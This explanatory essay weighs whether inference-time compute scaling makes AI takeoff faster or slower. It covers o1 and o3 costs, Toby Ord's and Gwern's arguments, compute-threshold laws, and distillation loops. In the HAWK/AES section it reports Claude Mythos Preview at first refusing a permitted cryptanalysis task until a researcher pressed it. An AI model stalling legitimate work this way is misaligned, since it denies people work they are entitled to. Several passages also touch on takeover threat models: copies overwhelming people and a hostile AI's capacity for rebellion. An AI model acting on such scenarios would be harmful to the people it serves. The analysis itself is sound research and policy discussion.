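# Does inference-time compute scaling make AI takeoff faster or slower?

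## September 2024 to January 2025: OpenAI shows that longer thinking buys better answers

Inference scaling means improving an AI system's results by using more computation each time someone runs it. It became central to AI development in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how it affects AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff that lasts months or a few years counts as fast.

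Inference-time compute scaling could make takeoff slower or faster. If the first human-level system needs a great deal of computation for every task, its owner can run only a limited number of copies, and each may cost more than the person it would replace. That would slow both takeoff and diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first demonstration to wide use. But more thinking also brings out abilities that would otherwise have to wait for a bigger model, so the first human-level system may arrive earlier. A task that takes thousands of dollars of computation one year may also take only a few dollars the next, and developers can train cheap models on the answers of expensive ones. The net effect depends on how much ability improves with more thinking, how much that thinking costs, and how fast the cost falls.

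### Paying once and paying every time

Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to create a model, however many people then use it. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation used each time the model runs.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model that goes on to answer a trillion questions. Training then adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each answer. If the company instead gets the same quality by having the model think for a dollar's worth of computation per question, the answers cost $1 trillion in total. But for a single very hard question, a few thousand dollars of thinking costs far less than a new training run.

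Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and AI, calls the older arrangement "train once, deploy many". A developer may use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, but running one copy takes only a few dozen. The same chips can therefore run many copies once training ends, though inference scaling reduces how many.

### How more tokens become better answers

A language model writes one token (about three quarters of a word) at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. A model that must answer immediately can therefore do very little computation, however hard the question. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it can do more computation and store partial results, because it reads back what it has already written.

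Researchers knew by 2022 that asking a model to reason step by step helped. OpenAI added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 learned in this way to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that wasn't working. Models trained like this are known as reasoning models. They can learn to write longer answers without being taught to. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, pointed out in a Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs* (2026), that when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning, the answers grew longer and more accurate together.

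A cruder way to use inference compute is to run the model many times on the same question and take the most common answer. The attempts can run in parallel, whereas a chain of thought has to unfold in order. But extra attempts soon add little. In an example from Brown's lecture, voting this way raised the score of Google's Minerva model from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, and the gains had flattened out before 100 attempts.

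### Reading the o1 chart

OpenAI's announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, the other against the compute used for thinking during the exam. On the second chart, accuracy rises from roughly 20% to roughly 80% as compute increases about 100-fold, and the points lie close to a straight line.

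The line is straight only because the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. A gain of 60 percentage points over a factor of 100 is about 30 points for each factor of ten. If a 20% score requires one unit of compute, 50% requires ten units and 80% requires a hundred. The second 30-point gain therefore takes 90 extra units, compared with nine for the first.

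Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has become the main proponent of the view that inference scaling slows takeoff, thought many readers had missed this. Charts of technical progress usually have the logarithmic scale on the vertical axis, where a straight line understates exponential growth. OpenAI put it on the horizontal axis instead. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Ord argued that this makes the result look better than it is, because costs have to grow exponentially for accuracy to rise steadily. He also noted that OpenAI had put no numbers on the compute axis, so readers can work out ratios of compute but not amounts.

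One would expect brute force to need compute that grows exponentially with accuracy. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues ran ordinary models up to thousands of times per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Their curves, like o1's, look straight on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80% of problems solved. Ord guessed that o1 does better than brute force, but the published chart isn't enough to tell whether he was right.

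OpenAI's other figures give some idea of where the returns diminish. With one attempt per question, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's earlier model. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the consensus of 64 attempts raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

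### o3 and the $4,560 puzzle

Three months later, on 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, whose results on the ARC-AGI benchmark drew public attention to the cost of longer thinking. ARC-AGI consists of coloured-grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. People find them easy, but GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested a preview of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles at two compute settings and published the scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

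| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Higher compute (about 172 times more) | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Paid human | – | – | about $5 |

At the higher setting, o3 produced about 57 million tokens per puzzle. The extra compute raised its score by 12 percentage points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase, compared with 30 on the middle stretch of the o1 chart. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since any curve has to flatten as it nears 100%.

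The dollar figures are less reliable than the scores. The o3 that OpenAI later sold was a different model, so ARC Prize had to use another model's price. Its first estimate for the higher setting was about $3,000. In spring 2025 the foundation raised this to around $30,000, as reported in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. In December 2025 it recalculated everything at the list price of a later product, o3-pro, which gives the figures above. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company knows how much that helped.

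Based on this result, Ord's best guess in an essay for Forethought was that AI would beat the 88% score at human cost in under six years. Estimates at the time suggested that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and that better hardware cut the cost of that compute a further 1.4 times, for a combined reduction of roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold cost gap between o3 and a human would close in about five years, so on this reading OpenAI had given an early look at what would be affordable in 2030.

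The price fell far faster. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* (2025) reports that by December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the same benchmark at around $12 a puzzle, roughly 390 times less than a year earlier. That is still more than the $5 a human costs, but nearly all of the gap closed in one year. One benchmark can mislead, since developers had every reason to work on this one and 1,024 attempts per puzzle was a wasteful way to get the original score, but fourfold a year was clearly too low a rate for this task. ARC Prize had also noted with the o3 results that the benchmark was saturating, and was preparing a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Early tests suggested that o3 might score under 30% on it even at high compute.

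### What a unit of thinking is worth in training

To compare a model that thinks longer with one that had more training, one needs an exchange rate. Researchers at Epoch AI worked on this before reasoning models existed. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, looked at several techniques and found that each could typically save about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of one kind of compute, at the price of somewhat more than one order of the other. From this and an earlier study of board games, Ord took the range that ten times more inference is often worth about 3 to 10 times more training. Ord then proposed a rule of thumb near the middle of the range, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

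effective orders of magnitude = orders of training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Suppose a developer wants to match a model with 100 times more training compute through longer thinking alone. A hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude. Dividing 2 by 0.7 gives about 2.86 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or a little over 700 times more for every answer. In the other direction, 100 times more inference compute gives the same improvement as 1.4 orders of magnitude more training compute, or about 25 times more.

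Newer data roughly agree. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models whose training compute differed by a factor of ten. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the models with less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens and those with more needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would match Ord's 0.7 almost exactly, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14. That is nearer 1.2 orders and implies a rate of about 0.9. Both rates fall within the older range.

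The rule holds only up to a limit, which the formula leaves out. For every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped improving past some number of tokens, although that number has generally grown over time. The rate also varies with the task. When answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm, as with a formal proof or a program that has to pass tests, Villalobos and Atkinson thought that a million times more inference could usefully replace a thousand times more training. For example, a version of OpenAI's o1 tuned for programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, which in effect let it use the contest's judge to check its answers, it scored 362, above the gold-medal line.

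Search and long reasoning save training compute but use more inference compute, while distillation and overtraining do the opposite. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger or slower one so that it gives similar answers with less compute. Overtraining trains a smaller model on far more data than would make the best use of the training budget. By one of the 2023 estimates, using 100 times more training compute in this way cuts the compute needed for each later use by a factor of ten. That is well worth it for a model that will answer billions of questions, but not for one that will answer only a few. Villalobos and Atkinson inferred that companies would sell the versions that were cheaper to run, and that more capable versions that were more expensive to run probably existed out of public view.

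### What OpenAI's people claimed

Noam Brown worked on poker programs before he worked on language models. His group at Carnegie Mellon University entered a program called Claudico against four professionals in 2015, and it lost. Its successor Libratus, which used much more computation to plan during play, won in 2017. Brown claims, based on this history, that even a fairly short search can match a model hundreds or thousands of times larger, according to a January 2025 comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern on Kidd's *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. The notes to a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, give a higher figure of 1,000 to 10,000 times.

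These ratios seem hard to reconcile with Ord's rule that matching 1,000 times more training takes about 19,000 times more inference. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting point. A game program that plays without searching uses very little computation, whereas DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero ran its network thousands of times for each move when it searched. Even a few seconds of search therefore multiplies the computation by a very large factor. Brown's ratios describe the step from almost no thinking to some thinking in games with exact rules, and they don't show how much the next tenfold increase would improve results on an open-ended task.

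Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, openly acknowledged the diminishing returns on the day of the o3 announcement, remarking that it would be strange to be able to buy marginally more performance for exponentially more money. In February 2025 he stated this as a general law in *Three Observations* (2025), writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He also observed that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His example was the 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

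Measurements support some of these claims better than others. The logarithmic relationship fits the o1 chart. The plateaus in inference scaling, including one in OpenAI's own GPQA figures, fit less well with Altman's further suggestion that one can spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and keep getting predictable gains. The 150-fold fall is in the price per token. A reasoning model may write a hundred times more tokens than its predecessor to finish the same task, so a customer's bill can rise even as the price per token falls.

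Since then OpenAI's leaders have mostly revised the tenfold figure upwards. Late in 2025 Altman called a 300-fold fall in a year "nuts" and admitted he had consistently underestimated the trend, as Aigazine reported. The fall was from $200 a puzzle for o3's lower setting on ARC-AGI, as then priced, to 67 cents for GPT-5.1, which scored slightly less. ARC Prize later put the o3 price at $26, which makes the fall nearer 40-fold, still four times Altman's original rate. In March 2026 Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said that the cost of running a leading model had dropped 100-fold in 18 months, or about 22-fold a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026). TeamDay's *Sam Altman*, a summary of a 2026 appearance by Altman, gives a thousandfold fall from o1 to GPT-5.4 in about 16 months. Neither report of these 2026 remarks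 ties its figure to a fixed task and score, and both men were describing their own company's products.

Brown's recent statements are about how much thinking people now buy. According to the Stanford lecture, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, while current systems run for days or weeks. In the conversation *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, Brown said that the field still underestimates inference compute and that a single benchmark score means little unless we know how much was spent to get it. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view through experiments. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the compute limit changes both an agent's measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move.

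The lecture also includes a prediction that a capability costing $1 million today "might" cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold fall. A fall that large would take four years at Altman's rate of tenfold a year, and about a year and a half at the rate the ARC-AGI price fell between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

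## 2025: The case that expensive thinking slows takeoff, and where it does not apply

Forecasts of a fast takeoff used to rest partly on how many copies of a new AI system its developer could run on the chips that trained it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky estimated that whoever built the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip, which might soon bring their number into the billions.

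Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a lower figure of "millions" of copies in October 2024. He repeated it in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, along with an estimate that each copy would work 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

Longer thinking lowers both figures, and after OpenAI announced o3, three writers considered by how much.

### From hundreds of millions to 20,000

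Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, wrote *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* in January 2025, when o3 seemed to cost about $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle. Kidd expected leading models to cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had assumed. Developers would then have less of a "deployment overhang", the capacity to use a system on an enormous scale as soon as they have trained it. This made Kidd less worried about AI systems overwhelming people by number or speed, and slightly more worried about systems that are simply cleverer. But Kidd also believed that inference costs were falling tenfold a year, which would cancel the 1,000-fold increase in three years. The ARC-AGI price went on to fall at a rate of 390-fold a year, which would cancel it in about 14 months.

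In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated how large an AI workforce OpenAI could run. OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on computing, or $570,000 an hour. If that tripled every year, it would reach about $15 million an hour after three years. Greenblatt supposed that a top human expert costs $300 an hour and that the first AI to match one costs ten times as much, or $3,000 an hour. The budget would pay for 5,000 such AIs at a time. Each can work about four times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 20,000 people.

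Greenblatt called this a low-effort calculation, and its result changes in proportion to the assumed price. If the AI cost the same as the expert, the figure would be 200,000. Even so, it is hundreds or thousands of times below the earlier estimates.

Greenblatt did not expect the shortage to last. GPT-4o mini was roughly 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and arrived about a year and a half later, so the price fell around 20-fold a year. If AI systems helped with the research and raised the rate to 50-fold, 20,000 human equivalents would become a million within a year. In reply to a comment, Greenblatt wrote that the shortage might last only three months or less. Even a brief shortage would change the order of events, because by the time expert-level AI is plentiful, its owner can also afford to run a few systems well beyond any expert.

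### Ord's argument, step by step

Toby Ord gave the fullest version of the case in the essay that Forethought published in February 2025, then revised it that October for GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers what happens if developers put most of their extra computation into deployment (answering users) while the underlying models stay near the level of GPT-5 or improve slowly.

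Suppose a system needs 100 times more inference per task than an equally capable one that got its ability from training. The same chips can then do only 1% as many tasks per day. This is equivalent to running the original number of copies 100 times slower, in which case Amodei's copies would work at human speed or below.

Longer thinking also raises the price of running AI. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord noted that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times more computation. He supposed that AI would transform the economy after two more such steps. If developers achieve that 10,000-fold increase through longer thinking, a system that would have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour. This assumes that inference substitutes for training at one to one, which is more favourable to inference than Ord's 0.7 rule. Part of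 the difference is that a more heavily trained model usually has more weights and so also costs more to run.

If AI labor cost $1 an hour, companies would try to move all kinds of jobs to AI at once. At $10,000 an hour, most would keep employing people, and the developer would have little profit to spend on chips for more copies. The high price would therefore interrupt, for a time, the feedback loop Karnofsky describes, in which AI copies earn the money to run more copies. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, added that a hostile AI would also be weaker, since the world might not have enough chips to run the copies it would need for a rebellion.

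Meanwhile, anyone willing to pay could study such a system before it had much effect on the world. Ord suggested demonstrating superhuman intelligence to the United Nations General Assembly for six hours, which would cost $6 million at $1 million an hour. Safety researchers could use the same period to examine what motivates these systems.

How long high costs slow takeoff depends on how fast prices fall. Ord expects use to spread as the cost falls from $10,000 an hour to $5,000, then $2,000, then $1,000, with new groups of customers at each level. If $100 an hour is low enough to compete with skilled people, a tenfold yearly fall from $10,000 would reach that price in two years. At the rate seen on ARC-AGI, it would take about nine months, which would hardly slow takeoff. Ord replies that costs will stop falling at some unknown level, and progress might stall while the systems are still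 too expensive for almost every task.

The assumption about deployment matters just as much. Ord relied on reports from late 2024 that larger training runs had disappointed the leading companies. He also pointed to Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, which used around 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in the later stages of its training but in his view didn't improve much. He called this evidence inconclusive, and thought companies could instead speed up progress by using long reasoning to train better models.

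### Who gets the expensive answers

Until late 2024, anyone could buy the best AI system on the market for about $20 a month. OpenAI then began charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference. Ord expects more such price tiers, with new abilities reaching rich customers first and everyone else as prices fall.

He is more concerned about internal use. A company, or its country's government, could run an unreleased model with a million times the usual inference on work it considers important. Much existing regulation applies only once a developer releases a model, so outsiders might not find out.

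AI abilities would also be more uneven across kinds of work. Ord expects extra thinking to help with tasks whose answers are easy to check and with jobs that take people a long time. A user can spend 1,000 times more on a hard proof and nothing extra on an easy question, whereas a larger model costs more to run on every task.

Longer thinking also changes what someone gains by obtaining a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. A developer who publishes the weights gives away the computation already spent on training. If most of the cost comes from running the model, anyone who downloads or steals the weights still has to supply their own chips. Kidd noted that a smaller model which relies on long thinking is easier to copy out of a data centre, but thought that a terrorist group would struggle to pay for much output from it. Ord agreed about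 large-scale use but was less reassured about someone who needs only a few answers, for example on how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. Such a person can afford long thinking on those few questions, so more models become dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Sudden jumps on a few tasks

The same exception covers any small number of valuable tasks. If a task takes $100,000 of inference, a million such tasks cost $100 billion, which rules out mass use for now. But a company, a government or a rich individual can easily pay for one. Ord pointed out that someone who used 100,000 times the normal inference on a few tasks could suddenly work at the level of a new tier of model. AI can therefore spread slowly through the economy while the best-funded users make sudden jumps in capability. If they work on AI research, a jump can speed up takeoff directly, because one better algorithm makes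 every copy of the AI cheaper to run.

Test-time compute overhang is ability that a model already has but shows only when someone pays for far more inference. It makes a model's abilities hard to know in advance. *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, raised this as a problem for outside evaluators. They get very limited time with a model before they have to finish their report, while its owner can run it for longer or build better tools around it.

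Spending more on inference does not by itself raise a model's ability without limit. Ord acknowledged that getting past the plateaus in inference scaling takes substantial research. Models tend to become incoherent when their chains of thought become ten times longer, unless developers train them to stay coherent. Gwern, in a comment on Kidd's post, compared search to a stimulant that raises a score immediately but "asymptotes hard". If searching more positions were enough, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s. Beyond some point, only a better model can pick out the positions worth searching.

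### What $100,000 of thinking found in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to halve HAWK's effective key strength. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

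For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and Anthropic's program recovered one in a few hours on one server. The larger versions are still far from breakable. For HAWK-512, the number of steps fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸.

Several copies of the model worked in parallel, reading the literature and running experiments. One of them rejected the key idea too early, and another worked out how to use it. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave project-management advice. Straznickas and Weis explain in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the result also drew on earlier human work. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown in 2025 that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would reveal the key, and Mythos Preview found such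 a symmetry.

The AI cost about $1,700 an hour, well above what any human cryptographer earns. But at Greenblatt's $300 an hour, $100,000 buys only about 330 hours of an expert's time, or two months of full-time work, so the AI was probably good value on this task.

It is harder to say how much of the success came from longer thinking and how much from a better model. Anthropic did not report results for Mythos Preview with a smaller budget or for an older model with the same budget. It did report that only a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers, which suggests that the better model mattered a great deal.

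*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), published at the same time, allows a closer comparison, though with Mythos 5, a different model from the one that attacked HAWK. The benchmark gave five models the same limits on time and resources. Mythos 5 broke 86% of the schemes that have known practical attacks, and the others broke 65 to 76%. The benchmark also included weakened versions of schemes with no known practical attack. Mythos 5 broke 17% of the hardest of these, and the others broke 7 to 8.5%. Since all five worked under the same limits, this gap comes mainly from the models.

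Inference compute mattered too. When a model failed, it had usually found the right weakness but run out of budget before it had a working attack. More time would probably have helped in some of these cases, but in others the model had handed the problem to a general-purpose solver that might never have finished. Fluri and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 was considerably ahead of the others once it had enough inference compute, so a better model seems to get more out of the same extra compute. The HAWK attack probably needed both a better model and extra compute, and an older model might have spent the $100,000 without finding anything.

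Anthropic's second result was hard to check. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster. This also cost around $100,000, and the model produced a billion tokens. It refused to try at first, on the grounds that nobody could improve on existing attacks, and a researcher had to keep urging it on. Researchers could confirm the HAWK attack by using it to recover a key, but the AES attack is far too slow for anyone to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month making sure it was correct. Such human checking limits how quickly expensive thinking can turn into results that people rely on.

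### Laws that count training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models or companies need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing "systemic risk". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP together with a revenue test. President Biden's executive order on AI also used 10²⁶ FLOP before his successor rescinded it.

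Ord illustrates the problem with a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. Its training compute is ten times below the European threshold and 100 times below the Californian one, but it performs like a model well above both. The example slightly overstates the gain, since the 0.7 rule would put the model at about 6 × 10²⁶. It also assumes a task on which performance keeps improving over four orders of magnitude of inference. OpenAI's o3 used that much more compute on ARC-AGI than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, but Ruiloba Portilla's data on science questions show scores levelling off, so for now the example applies to some tasks and not to a model's general ability.

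Adding inference to the total would not solve this. Ord took GPT-4's training text to be ten trillion words. If an ordinary answer is 1,000 words long, a million times more thinking comes to a billion words, or 0.01% of the training text. Mythos Preview wrote nearly a billion words in its work on AES. One such run would barely change a count of all the compute a model had used, even if its result were dangerous. A rule that covered it would have to regulate how people use models as well as which models exist, which Ord considers much harder. Inference can also run on chips in many places, so watching the largest data centres would miss some of it.

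Researchers disagreed about thresholds even before o1. Ord cites Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's 2024 paper for the main advantage of thresholds, that they single out the few potentially dangerous systems and exempt the great majority of models. Sara Hooker's 2024 paper was about their limitations. In February 2025 Ord wrote that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach", and he told 80,000 Hours that he didn't think anyone could overcome the problem. By October he had softened his position. He thought that governments need not abandon thresholds, since heavily trained models also benefit from longer thinking and the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold.

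He now suggests adjusting the compute thresholds. Regulators could test models with a large inference budget instead of relying on quick answers. They could add a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to think at length, although this would make the rule less clear, and clarity is its main virtue. Or they could rely more on measured abilities and less on compute.

The EU has the most room to do this. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference compute into account, and Article 51 of the AI Act lets the AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. Ord thinks that SB 53 would not permit a switch to capabilities. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has a revenue test of $500 million a year, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

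A revenue test covers the developers that can best afford to run their own models at great length, but it does not cover well-funded customers. A group that downloads a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and spends $100,000 running it would fall outside both state laws. The European rules for systemic risk would apply to the model only if the AI Office had designated it.

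## 2025 to 2026: The case that takeoff stays fast

Ord's case for a slower takeoff applies when developers spend most of their extra computation on answering users. In January 2025 Gwern, commenting on Kidd's post, suggested that a company would do better to use a model like o1 to produce training data for its successor than to answer users. When o1 reaches a right answer after many false starts, the company can cut the false starts and train the next model on the reasoning that remains. The next model then needs less searching on similar problems and can spend its long thinking on harder ones.

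A high running cost then gives a model's owner a reason to keep it private. If the model would cost 1,000 times more to deploy than current models, the owner can keep training and distilling until a better model costs only 100 times more, then 10 times more, and eventually less than current models. Customers would see only the final, cheap model. Gwern saw signs that costs could fall this far. Altman had said that o3-mini would beat o1 on many coding tasks at far lower cost, and DeepSeek was charging about a twentieth of o1's price for its R1 model.

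This would also change who pays for the thinking. In a later forum discussion, Ord argued that long thinking is hard to sell, because many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI and would have to pay $1,000 a day if the next big improvement took 1,000 times more inference. But a company that uses the thinking to train a model pays for it once and can spread the cost over everyone who later uses the model.

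### How AlphaGo Zero made search cheap

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which Gwern and Ord both use as their example, improved itself this way in 2017. Its neural network took a board position and output possible moves and an estimate of who would win. To choose a move in training, the program ran the network thousands of times to search through possible continuations, which made it play much better than the network could alone. After the program had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind adjusted the network so that the moves it favored without search came closer to the moves chosen with search. The improved network then made the next round of search stronger.

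From the total of 29 million games, Ord works out that the program went through this loop about 1,160 times. It started from random play. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it stopped improving. These are the final ratings on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players:

| Player | Elo rating |
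|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |

Distillation let the network play at a professional level without search, using a tiny fraction of the computation. But it was 684 Elo points below AlphaGo Lee, which means it would have lost about 98 games in 100 against it. Clearly superhuman play still needed some search, although Gwern notes that looking a few moves ahead was enough. If AI research followed the same pattern, the shortage of human-level AI workers would end quickly, and only the most capable systems would stay expensive to run.

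Ord accepts that such a loop could shorten the time to artificial general intelligence. Each round might take much less time than training a new model from scratch. He also mentions reports that OpenAI trained o3 partly on the output of many runs of o1.

### Whether the loop works for language models

A game of Go always ends with a winner, so training can use the result to judge whether the moves were good. Readers of Gwern's comment asked what could provide that signal for other kinds of work. Computers can test programs and check formal proofs, but there is no similar test for a proof in ordinary English or a summary of a book. If another model does the grading, its knowledge may limit how far the system can improve. Checking only the final answer is also risky. One reader reported that o1 reached the right answer with a wrong proof on nearly every problem of the Putnam, a university mathematics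 contest. In laboratory science, checking a prediction can take months.

Gwern replied that strict standards at the start would leave nothing to train on, since perhaps one attempt in 1,000 is usable, and that it would be better to accept any route to a correct answer at first and demand sound reasoning later. This approach helps with sloppy proofs, but not with questions whose answers nobody can check.

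Others doubted that the method would keep working at a larger scale. One critic noted in early 2025 that other developers had roughly matched o3-mini on benchmarks by training on only 15,000 to 120,000 problems, which suggested a one-time gain from a limited stock of checkable problems. Gwern similarly thought that unless the new skills transfer to very different tasks, this kind of training might raise benchmark scores once, and progress would then return to its usual pace. In October 2025 Ord wrote that the loop might stall early or take years of engineering, and that nobody had yet seen an AI company make it work for language models.

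If training were moving the benefits of long thinking into the model, models should improve even when their answers stay the same length. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, found some improvement of this kind, but too little to drive AI progress. Reinforcement learning mostly helped models make good use of longer chains of thought. In a preprint of the same analysis, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Developers could make such large increases at first because they started with very little of this training. Ord concluded that most further gains from reinforcement learning would need longer and more expensive answers.

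This counts against the idea that ordinary reinforcement learning makes long thinking unnecessary. It bears less on deliberate distillation, which is meant to make answers cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord's data on reinforcement learning were limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The fall in cost matters more for takeoff than the method that produces it.

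One of the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario discussed below, gave an example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 needed about a fifth as many tokens as Sonnet 4.5, released about two months earlier, to reach the same high score on a programming benchmark. Each Opus 4.5 token cost 1 to 1.7 times as much, so reaching that score became roughly three to five times cheaper.

The same forecaster compared the time horizons of GPT-4o and GPT-5. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-4o levelled off at about ten minutes however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 reached more than two hours, so GPT-5 can't be just an old model with a larger token budget. But GPT-5 had also been trained to use a larger budget, so the comparison is compatible with Ord's account too.

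### Forethought's model of accelerating research

Distillation is one of many ways to get more from the same chips, and AI systems that do research could look for all of them. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what happens once AI can do all the work of AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. They use "software" to mean everything except the hardware, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model.

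They start with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

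The model sums this up in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A technique that makes AI more capable counts as a doubling if it raises research output as much as running twice as many copies would. When r is 1, each doubling of software needs twice as much work as the last and there are twice as many researchers to do it, so the pace stays constant. In general:

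time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one

If the first doubling takes a month, the formula gives these times for ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 6 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | under 3 months |

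Small differences in r therefore matter a lot, but the evidence is consistent with a wide range of values. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson add an allowance for improvements that these figures leave out, such as new abilities, and their best guess is about 1 to 4.

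All these figures come from years when researchers also had a growing supply of chips for experiments. If the extra chips produced some of the gains, r would be lower with a fixed supply. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But they concede that if the best systems become much larger, researchers may learn little about them from experiments on small models.

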